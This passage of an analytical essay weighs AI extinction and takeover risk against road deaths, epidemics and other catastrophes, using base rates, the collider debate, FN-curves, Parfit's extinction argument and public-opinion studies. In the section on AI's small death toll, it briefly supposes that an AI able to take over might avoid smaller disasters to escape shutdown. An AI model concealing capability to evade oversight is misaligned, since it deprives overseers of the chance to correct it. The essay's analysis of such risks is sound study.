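Schaffner's view was easier to defend in January. SARS, an earlier coronavirus, had killed 774 people worldwide but no Americans. MERS, another coronavirus, had infected only two people in the United States, and both survived. But two outbreaks that did little harm in the United States are weak evidence about a third, especially when one rare, large outbreak can do more harm than all the small ones together.

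In January 2020, flu was killing far more Americans than the new coronavirus, but it was a mistake to treat that as a forecast. Mother Jones (2020) published a similar article that month and changed its headline on 26 March, adding a note that the world's understanding of the virus had "changed considerably".

### The death tolls of 72 epidemics

In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, Pasquale Cirillo and Taleb (2020) tried to measure how heavy-tailed epidemics are. They collected death toll estimates for 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. The median toll was 76,000, but the average was 4.9 million. The Black Death accounts for 39% of the deaths in their data. Adding the Plague of Justinian, the 1918 flu and HIV/AIDS brings the share to 82%.

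Cirillo and Taleb fitted a power law to the largest epidemics. Under a power law, the chance that an epidemic kills more than x people is proportional to x^(−1/ξ), where ξ (the Greek letter xi) measures how heavy the tail is. They estimated ξ at 1.62, so an epidemic ten times as deadly is only about four times as rare, since 10^(1/1.62) ≈ 4.1.

Each time the death toll rises tenfold, the chance falls only about fourfold, so the larger epidemics contribute about 2.4 times as much to the average as the smaller ones. If deaths could increase without limit, the average would be infinite, as it is whenever ξ is 1 or more.

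Deaths can't increase without limit, because an epidemic can't kill more people than there are. Cirillo and Taleb set the maximum at 7.7 billion, the world's population in 2020, and used a formula to stretch the scale so that this maximum becomes infinity. Leaving out their small adjustment for the minimum size of an epidemic, it is:

stretched deaths = −7.7 billion × ln(1 − real deaths ÷ 7.7 billion)

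| Real deaths | Stretched deaths |
|---|---|
| 137.5 million (the Black Death) | 138.7 million |
| 1 billion | 1.07 billion |
| 7 billion | 18.5 billion |
| 7.7 billion | Infinite |

The formula barely changes the death toll of any past epidemic. It lets the researchers fit a power law, which has no maximum, to the stretched numbers and convert the result back into real deaths. For epidemics that kill more than about 200,000 people, they got an average of 20.1 million deaths, compared with 13.9 million in the historical data. They call the higher figure a "shadow mean" because it allows for epidemics larger than any so far.

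The estimate of ξ is very uncertain. Its standard error is 0.52, so the usual 95% range is about 0.6 to 2.6, which includes values below 1, where the average would be finite even without a maximum. Cirillo and Taleb checked their result by changing every death toll by up to 20% and by leaving out up to seven epidemics, and ξ stayed above 1. Those checks test for the effect of errors in the records, but they don't reduce the uncertainty from having only 25 epidemics in the tail.

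*Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (2020) reanalysed the same data and found that a power law may fit, but that other distributions with less extreme tails could fit equally well. Righetti used one common alternative, the log-normal distribution, for epidemic size, and it still allows a few large epidemics to dominate the total. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about epidemics larger than any on record.

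Cirillo and Taleb's shadow mean makes it possible to compare average deaths from epidemics and car accidents, though they are right that last year's counts can't be compared. Their data include 25 epidemics that killed about 200,000 people or more, roughly one every 98 years. At the shadow mean of 20.1 million deaths each, that is about 205,000 deaths a year, or 18% of the world's road deaths. Six of the 25 began after 1900, or one every 20 years. At that rate, the average is about a million deaths a year, or 87% of road deaths. The range is wide, but it is more useful to a government than no comparison.

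### Counting past catastrophes

Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, counted wars, famines, natural disasters and forced labour as well as epidemics in *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*. He took the death tolls from Wikipedia and divided them by the world's population at the time. He found 11 events since 1500 that killed at least 1% of humanity within a decade, which works out to about a 2% chance of such an event each year.

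One per cent of today's world population is 82 million people. A 2% yearly chance of at least that many deaths means at least 1.64 million expected deaths a year, more than the 1.16 million people who die on the world's roads each year.

Steinhardt found that, among events that killed more than 1% of humanity, those ten times as deadly were about ten times as rare. That gives a 0.2% yearly chance of an event that kills at least 10% of humanity, or about 5% over 25 years. The yearly chance is twice the 0.1% implied by the two great plagues that Meyer mentioned.

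With only 11 events, the true rate for the 1% threshold could be about 1% to 4% a year, even if it has stayed constant since 1500. Steinhardt also suspects that historians missed many earlier disasters. Catastrophes have become less common since about 1960, and better food production may have permanently reduced famines. But at 2% a year, there is a 27% chance of going 65 years without an event that kills 1% of humanity, so the recent calm is only weak evidence that the world has become safer.

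None of the past catastrophes Steinhardt examined was caused mainly by a new technology. Steinhardt treats this as a reason to lower the estimate for AI, but also asks what the past causes had in common. Epidemics spread by copying themselves, and armies do damage because people coordinate. AI systems can copy themselves and might coordinate in much larger groups than people can. Steinhardt uses history to estimate a 5% chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity in the next 25 years, and judges that AI adds another 10 percentage points for these reasons.

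In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Zach Freitas-Groff tried to base more of the estimate on past cases by collecting groups of events that resemble the arrival of AI more capable than people. He used each group to estimate the chance that such AI causes human extinction by 2070, and the results ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6.

One group consists of past inventions that seemed threatening, none of which caused extinction. Freitas-Groff used a standard statistical rule for estimating the rate of an event that has never happened. After n such inventions without an extinction, the estimated chance that the next invention causes one is 0.5 ÷ (n + 1).

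| Threatening inventions so far | Estimated chance that the next one causes extinction |
|---|---|
| 7 | 6.3% |
| 81 | 0.6% |

These are close to the highest and lowest estimates Freitas-Groff got from this group. The tenfold difference comes mainly from deciding what counts as a separate threatening invention. The 0.5 is also an assumption, and it matters a lot when there are no extinctions to count. Even 81 inventions without an extinction are strong evidence only against a risk above about 5.5% per invention, since at that level there would be a 1% chance of getting through all 81.

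Another group of past cases is much more worrying. Many large animals died out soon after humans arrived in new places, and Freitas-Groff's highest estimate for species lost to a more intelligent newcomer is 67%. Critics call this kind of argument "reference-class tennis", because each side can keep answering the other's example with one that suits it better. Freitas-Groff replies that the exercise at least shows which comparison a high or low estimate depends on. Someone who expects AI to resemble earlier inventions should worry much less than someone who expects it to resemble the arrival of humans in new places.

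Base rates therefore can't settle how dangerous AI is, but people can use them to question an estimate. In *Superforecasting*, Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner found that the best forecasters usually start from a base rate and then adjust it. A reader can ask someone who puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 50% what justifies such a large departure from the record of past inventions.

### AI's small death toll so far

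AI has killed far fewer people than cars or guns. Nobody has a complete count of deaths from AI, but if each of the more than 1,600 reports in the AI Incident Database described one death, the total would equal about 16 days of American road deaths. Most of the reports don't involve a death, although the database surely misses some cases. A government that wants to save as many lives as possible this year should spend its money on preventing road and gun deaths before AI accidents.

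The past toll is also a reasonable guide to some kinds of future harm. Self-driving car crashes are mostly separate events, like other crashes. If the number of these cars doubled and they became no safer, deaths from their crashes would roughly double.

The past record is much less informative about catastrophes. Hubinger's 10% averages about 1.05% a year. If that risk had already applied for the four years since OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chance of no catastrophe would have been 96%, compared with 100% if the risk were zero. Four years without a catastrophe therefore barely distinguish Hubinger's estimate from no risk at all. They are even less informative if the systems capable of a takeover don't exist yet, as most people who worry about one believe.

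Freitas-Groff tried to use the harm AI systems have caused so far to estimate extinction risk. The highest estimate was about 0.1% over 50 years, and Freitas-Groff calls the method a "tenuous and poor fit".

The years without an AI disaster do count against more extreme forecasts. A forecast in 2022 that AI had a 50% chance each year of causing a mass disaster would have implied only a 6% chance of reaching 2026 without one. Years without a disaster can discredit a warning that gives a date and a probability, as they did Garwin's, but not one that says disaster will come "eventually".

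Sceptics can make a better argument from the lack of medium-sized disasters. If AI accidents followed the pattern Steinhardt found for the largest catastrophes, events ten times as deadly would be ten times as rare. A 1% yearly chance of an accident that kills at least a million people would then imply about ten accidents a year that each kill at least 1,000. No known AI accident has killed 1,000 people, which is strong evidence that the pattern and the 1% chance are not both right.

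However, Steinhardt found that historical catastrophes that killed less than 1% of humanity were less common than this pattern predicts. AI disasters may not follow it either. A system able to take over might have good reason to avoid causing smaller disasters first, because they would lead people to shut it down. The lack of medium-sized AI disasters is therefore good evidence against a steady escalation from small accidents to large ones, but weak evidence against a sudden takeover.

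## Weighing many deaths at once against deaths spread out

An AI takeover could kill billions of people at once, while road deaths come one or two at a time all year. Peter Sandman's pair of hazards in *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events* raises the question of whether that difference matters if the average toll is the same. Hazard A causes 50 scattered deaths a year, and hazard B has a 1 in 10 chance of killing a neighbourhood of 5,000 people within a decade.

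Sandman's hazards also differ in who bears the danger. Under Hazard B, each person in the threatened neighbourhood has a 10% chance of dying within the decade, the same as everyone on Earth under Hubinger's estimate. Under Hazard A, each of 340 million Americans faces about 0.15 micromorts a year. Someone could therefore reject B because it is unfair to the neighbourhood, without thinking that 5,000 deaths at once are worse than the same number spread out. A cleaner test would give everyone the same personal risk in both cases.

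### The collider and the sharks

A dispute about a particle collider comes close to that test. In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was preparing to smash gold nuclei together, and some people feared this could create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would convert ordinary matter until it had consumed the Earth. Physicists had strong theoretical reasons to think this impossible. Two groups also used astronomical evidence to set upper limits on the risk, since cosmic rays cause similar collisions and haven't destroyed the Moon or made stars explode unusually often. One group put the chance of a quick catastrophe during the collider's ten-year life at less than 2 in 100 million, and called this limit "safe and stringent".

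Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, argued that it was neither. A typical American has roughly a 2 in 100 million chance of being killed by a shark in a given year, and hardly anyone worries about it. If each of the 6 billion people then alive had separately run that risk, about 120 would have been expected to die. The collider's limit is the same probability spread over ten years, so its yearly risk is a tenth of the shark risk. Over those ten years the expected number of deaths is also 120, but either nobody dies or everybody does.

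Álvaro de Rújula, who led a safety panel at the European laboratory CERN, called it "absurd" to multiply the limit by the world's population. Kent replies that no government would have approved an experiment certain to kill 120 bystanders, so a risk at the limit should have been unacceptable too. The limit is only the highest risk consistent with the astronomical evidence. Kent accepts that the true risk may be zero, but argues that the astronomical evidence alone was not reassuring enough.

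Some of the physicists' remarks support Kent's view that they hadn't thought carefully about scale. The group behind the limit of 2 in 100 million wrote that the collider could run safely for 500 million years. If the risk were as high as that limit allows, that long a run would have about a 63% chance of destroying the Earth. The other group wrote in a first draft that a limit of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error", although it allows 600,000 expected deaths. They removed the remark after Kent objected.

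### How low the limit should be

To find a better limit, Kent started from British policy on nuclear waste:

1. On Kent's reading, the policy doesn't accept a risk above one in a million a year of killing about five people. That is 0.000005 expected deaths a year.
2. For an event that kills 6 billion people to have the same expected toll, its yearly chance must be about 10⁻¹⁵, or one in a quadrillion.
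3. If society is averse to large losses, the limit should be lower still.
4. If future lives count, the loss is far larger. Ten billion people living 100 years each, for the billion years the Earth may stay habitable, makes 10¹⁷ lives. That is ten million times the present population, and it lowers the limit to 10⁻²² a year.

Even the looser of these limits is 100 million times stricter than the one Huw Price borrowed from aviation. Hubinger's estimate, averaged over the decade, is about ten trillion times the looser limit.

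The result depends heavily on using nuclear waste as the starting point. A limit based on the world's road deaths would be 1 in 7,100 a year, more than 100 billion times looser. Kent shows that calling the collider's limit safe was inconsistent with one strict policy, but society's other policies are also inconsistent with that policy.

Kent also considers the objection that the calculation ignores benefits. An experiment might lead to a discovery that saves many lives, and the chance of that could easily exceed 10⁻¹⁵. Kent accepts that such a benefit could justify taking a risk, but not that it could justify calling the risk negligible. Stefánsson gives an everyday example of this trade-off in *Catastrophic Risk*. People will cross a road to pick up a $10 bill, although a car might kill them.

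Another objection resembles the sceptic's argument about road deaths. Some people involved in collider policy proposed an "asteroid test", under which an artificial extinction risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids, roughly one in a billion a year. Kent answers that an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year couldn't defend itself by pointing out that far more people die of natural causes.

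### The case for counting every death equally

Kent's third step, aversion to large losses, is based on how people treat money. They buy insurance because losing a whole house is more than a hundred times as bad for them as losing a hundredth of its value. Kent assumes something similar about lives, that N deaths are at least N times as bad as one. The figure of 120 doesn't depend on this assumption, since it comes from counting every death equally.

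The analogy with money is weak. People value each dollar more when they have fewer, so each dollar they lose matters more to them than the one before. But a person killed alongside 999 others doesn't lose more than a person killed alone.

The best argument for counting all deaths equally is that giving extra weight to large disasters leads to more deaths. Suppose a government treats each death in a disaster as twice as bad as a death on its own, and can afford to prevent either 1,500 separate deaths or one disaster that would kill 1,000 people. It will prevent the disaster, and 500 more people will die than if it had prevented the separate deaths.

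Aversion to large losses can also conflict with fairness. Stefánsson imagines Ann and Bob as the only doctors in a remote village. In one option Ann is certain to die, and in the other each of them has an independent 50% chance of dying. The expected toll is one death either way, but the second option has a 25% chance of killing both. Someone who cares only about avoiding the larger loss would choose the option in which Ann is certain to die.

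The decision theorist Ralph Keeney showed in 1980 that this conflict always arises when people's risks are independent. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich point out in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* that real catastrophes rarely involve independent risks, and they extend the analysis to linked ones. *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* (2026) finds a related conflict between fairness and avoiding ambiguity about the total loss, whether or not the risks are independent.

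People sometimes have good reason to prefer that deaths come together. The economist Thomas Schelling imagined a family of four choosing among four planes, one of which has a fatal defect. Each person's chance of survival is the same whether they travel together or apart, but if they share a plane, nobody in the family is left to grieve for the others.

But the village has good reason to fear losing both doctors, because nobody would be left to treat the sick. The Health Council of the Netherlands' *Risk is more than just a number* (1996) warns that risk analyses often neglect indirect harm from serious accidents, such as economic damage and lost jobs, although this can be the most important part of the harm. A country that lost most of its people might stop functioning, and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that losing 200 million Americans at once would be much more than a million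 times as bad as losing 200.

Someone who counts every death equally can accept all of this by adding the indirect harm to the total. Adding indirect harm seems better than giving each death extra weight, because it explains why some large disasters are worse than others. It also means an AI catastrophe could be much worse than its death toll suggests.

### What people choose

Sandman expected people to tolerate hazard A and reject hazard B. Most experiments comparing bunched and scattered deaths suggest the opposite. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) lists 19 results from studies in which people made hypothetical decisions about other people's lives. In 13, people preferred to risk the larger loss. Three found aversion to large losses, and three were mixed.

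One study asked 222 people about accidents on the London Underground. Only 20% agreed that 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents, while 67% thought the separate accidents were worse. When asked how to spend a safety budget, 23% preferred to prevent large accidents.

Fairness may explain some of these choices. In another study, 53 people decided how to share a scarce serum among 100 islanders threatened by a disease. All but one gave every islander the same dose, although giving all the serum to half the islanders had the same expected number of deaths and made a very high death toll less likely. When the researchers asked which option was fairer, people nearly always named the one they had chosen.

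The exceptions fit Sandman's theory better. A study of nuclear accidents, which people dread, found aversion to large losses, and so did a study of 22 senior French officials. Wording also affects people's choices. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people how to respond to an outbreak that threatened 600 lives. 72% chose to save 200 people for certain when the options were described in terms of lives saved, but 78% chose to gamble on saving everyone when the same options were described in terms of deaths.

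These results are weak grounds for AI policy because the choices were hypothetical and most involved fewer than 1,000 people. A person's preference for 30 deaths in one train crash over 30 in several is little evidence of whether they would risk human extinction.

### Limits for larger and larger accidents

Regulators who want to control large accidents often use an FN-curve, a graph of how often events kill N or more people. They then draw a limit line that the curve should stay below. According to TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, the general form of the line is:

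yearly chance of N or more deaths ≤ C ÷ N^α

C is the highest acceptable chance of an accident that kills anyone, and α sets how quickly the limit falls as N grows. An accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times as rare if α is 1, and 100 times as rare if α is 2. The higher value reflects an aversion to large losses. The Netherlands uses α = 2 and C = 0.001 for hazardous sites such as chemical plants. The table compares the Dutch limit with one that has the same C but an α of 1.

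| Deaths in one accident | Limit in proportion to N (α = 1) | Limit in proportion to N² (α = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in 100,000 a year |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 billion |
| 100,000 or more | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10 trillion |

In the middle column, the number of deaths times the limit is always 0.001 a year. In the last column, the product shrinks from 0.0001 to 0.00000001, so the rule is 10,000 times stricter per expected death for the largest accidents than for the smallest. The Dutch limit falls by a factor of 10,000 between 1 death and 100. When Rheinberger studied how people traded off the size and frequency of road accidents, their choices implied that 100 deaths at once were only about 48 times as bad as one.

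Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) uses a single point instead of a line. Under HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if it is above 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE based this limit on industrial sites at Canvey Island on the Thames, whose risk ministers had judged just tolerable, and warns that the limit may not suit other dangers, such as burst dams.

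Extending the Dutch line to 8.2 billion deaths gives a limit of about 1.5 × 10⁻²³ a year, even stricter than Kent's. But the line applies to one industrial site, not to a technology that the whole world uses. American roads as a whole would fail it, since it allows one fatal accident per thousand years and the roads have tens of thousands a year.

*What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* (Evans and Verlander, 1997) argues that limit lines are inconsistent and can lead to unreasonable conclusions. An invented example using the line with α = 1 shows how. One plant sits exactly on the line for every toll from 1 to 100,000, so it passes. Its expected deaths are about 0.012 a year. Another plant has only one possible accident, which has a 1 in 500,000 chance each year of killing 1,000 people. It fails because the limit for that toll is 1 in a million, even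 though its expected deaths are 0.002 a year, a sixth of the first plant's.

Evans and Verlander would rather minimise the average harm from all possible accidents. A regulator could still treat large accidents as worse under this rule, but would have to say how much worse.

### What extinction adds

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes:

1. peace
2. a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people
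3. a nuclear war that kills everyone

With today's population, a war that killed 99% of people would cause about 8.1 billion deaths, and a war that killed everyone would cause another 82 million. Counting only deaths, the difference between peace and the first war is 99 times as large as the difference between the first war and extinction. Parfit expected most people to consider the first difference greater, but he thought the second was greater because survivors of the first war could rebuild, while extinction would end human history.

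Future people make up most of the loss on this view. Kent's rough figure of 10¹⁷ future lives would make extinction more than ten million times as bad as the war that kills 99%, provided the survivors recover. If they never rebuilt, the two wars would be much closer in badness.

One objection is that people who never exist can't be deprived of anything. Kent raises this by asking "a cost to whom?", and answers that extinction would be a loss both to the people who might have lived and to those alive now, who would have no successors. Kent admits that both answers have difficulties, but the second is easier to defend, because people alive today care about what will outlast them. But it doesn't justify multiplying by 10¹⁷, since their loss doesn't grow with every person who might have lived a million years from now.

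The figure also assumes that humanity would otherwise last a billion years. Under the 0.1% yearly extinction risk that the Stern Review assumed, humanity would last about 1,000 more years on average. That leaves 10¹¹ future lives, a million times fewer. This is still about 12 times the number of people alive today, but Parfit's second difference would exceed the first by much less.

Some critics object that this reasoning could lead a government to neglect people who are dying now. With 10¹⁷ lives at stake, cutting the chance of extinction by one in a trillion would save 100,000 expected lives, more than two years of American road deaths. Other critics doubt that the future will be good enough for its loss to be a tragedy on this scale.

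These disputes matter less for high estimates of AI risk, because a 10% chance of extinction means 820 million expected deaths even without counting future people. The disputes matter a great deal to someone who puts the risk at one in a billion, which means only about eight expected deaths among people alive today.

### How people judge extinction

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Schubert, Caviola and Faber tested Parfit's guess about what most people think. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. The researchers used 80% instead of 99% to make recovery more plausible. Participants who ranked the outcomes in that order, from best to worst, then chose whether the difference was greater between the first two or the last two.

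Some participants saw different versions of the question. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. A third reminded participants to consider the long-term consequences, and a fourth told them that humanity would enjoy a very long and happy future unless it went extinct. The table shows the share who thought the second difference was greater, which means they saw extinction as uniquely bad.

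| Version | UK public | US public | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | | |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | | |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | | |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit was right about the public. Schubert and colleagues think people judge this way because they focus on the immediate victims and forget the long term. The reminder supports this explanation, since it roughly doubled the share who thought the second difference was greater in both public samples. But it also told participants that humanity would have no future if everyone died, which may have hinted at the answer the researchers wanted. Even with the reminder, half or more of the public still thought the first difference was greater, and some of them may not value future people as Parfit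 did.

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) compare extinction directly with car crashes in a set of studies, *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*. They asked 251 Americans to rank eight issues by how much priority society should give them. On average, reducing the risk of extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and reducing the risk of car crashes came last.

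In another of their surveys, the median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, but thought it would have to be 30% to become society's top priority. The researchers tried to change this in an experiment with 1,000 people. They first asked half of them what chance of everyone in a city of one million dying would make that risk the top priority. This lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but it didn't change how people ranked extinction against issues such as healthcare. In another experiment, a lesson in multiplying probabilities by consequences didn't change the ranking either. People's priorities seem to depend on more than their estimates, so a striking comparison with road deaths may not change those priorities.

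### Numbness to large numbers

The psychologist Paul Slovic has another explanation for why people underrate very large disasters. He argues that each additional death provokes less feeling as the total grows, much as a candle adds little light to a bright room. He and his colleagues call this *psychophysical numbing*.

David Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues tested the idea in 1997. In one study, participants decided how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when a disease threatened 15,000 people and 100,000 when it threatened 290,000. In another study, people were less willing to send aid that would save 4,500 lives in a Rwandan refugee camp when the camp was larger.

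Participants seem to have based their judgments more on the share of people saved than on the number. That habit could distort comparisons with AI risk. Cutting the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points sounds trivial, although it would save 8.2 million expected lives. Halving American road deaths would sound like a major success, although it would save about 18,000 lives a year.

Rheinberger and Treich suggest that numbing may be one reason most studies don't find aversion to large losses. If so, those results are a poor guide to how much large disasters matter, because people may be failing to grasp the larger number of deaths rather than deciding that it counts for less. But numbing can't explain all the results. The people who shared out the serum were choosing between small numbers, and seem to have cared about fairness.

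### Harms that are not deaths

In the sterilisation version of the experiment by Schubert and colleagues, the worst catastrophe ends humanity without killing anyone, so counting deaths would give it a score of zero.

A comparison of expected deaths would also give zero for a takeover in which AI systems, or a few people who control them, permanently rule everyone else but keep them alive. Toby Ord counts such a permanent dystopia as an existential catastrophe. If AI had a 5% chance of causing one and no chance of killing anybody, the comparison would rank AI below bathtub drownings.

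The obvious fix is to convert lost freedom into an equivalent number of deaths, much as health economists count a year lived with a serious illness as a fraction of a year lost to death. Stefánsson notes that the formal definition of a catastrophic risk can cover the loss of any good, not only lives. The table applies the conversion to a 5% chance that all 8.2 billion people permanently lose their freedom.

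| How bad the loss is for each person, compared with death | Expected harm, in equivalent deaths |
|---|---|
| 1% as bad | 4.1 million |
| 10% as bad | 41 million |
| 50% as bad | 205 million |

Even the lowest figure is more than three times the world's yearly road toll, but the weights are invented. Researchers can ask patients how they rate life with an illness, but nobody has lived under permanent AI rule. People would also disagree about how much they had lost. Someone who was rich and healthy but could no longer vote might hardly mind, while someone else might consider losing the vote worse than death.

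Some losses don't fall on any one person. Kent lists other species, the record of their evolution and nearly all trace of human culture among the things that would be lost if the Earth were destroyed, and sees no sensible way to measure their value in human lives. In an AI takeover, people might keep their museums and libraries but lose the ability to decide what happens next.

A death count also leaves out how long a harm lasts. Everyone alive today could fare the same under a dictatorship that falls after 80 years as under one that never falls. The two differ almost entirely in what happens to people who haven't been born, so comparing them raises the same dispute about future people as Parfit's two wars.
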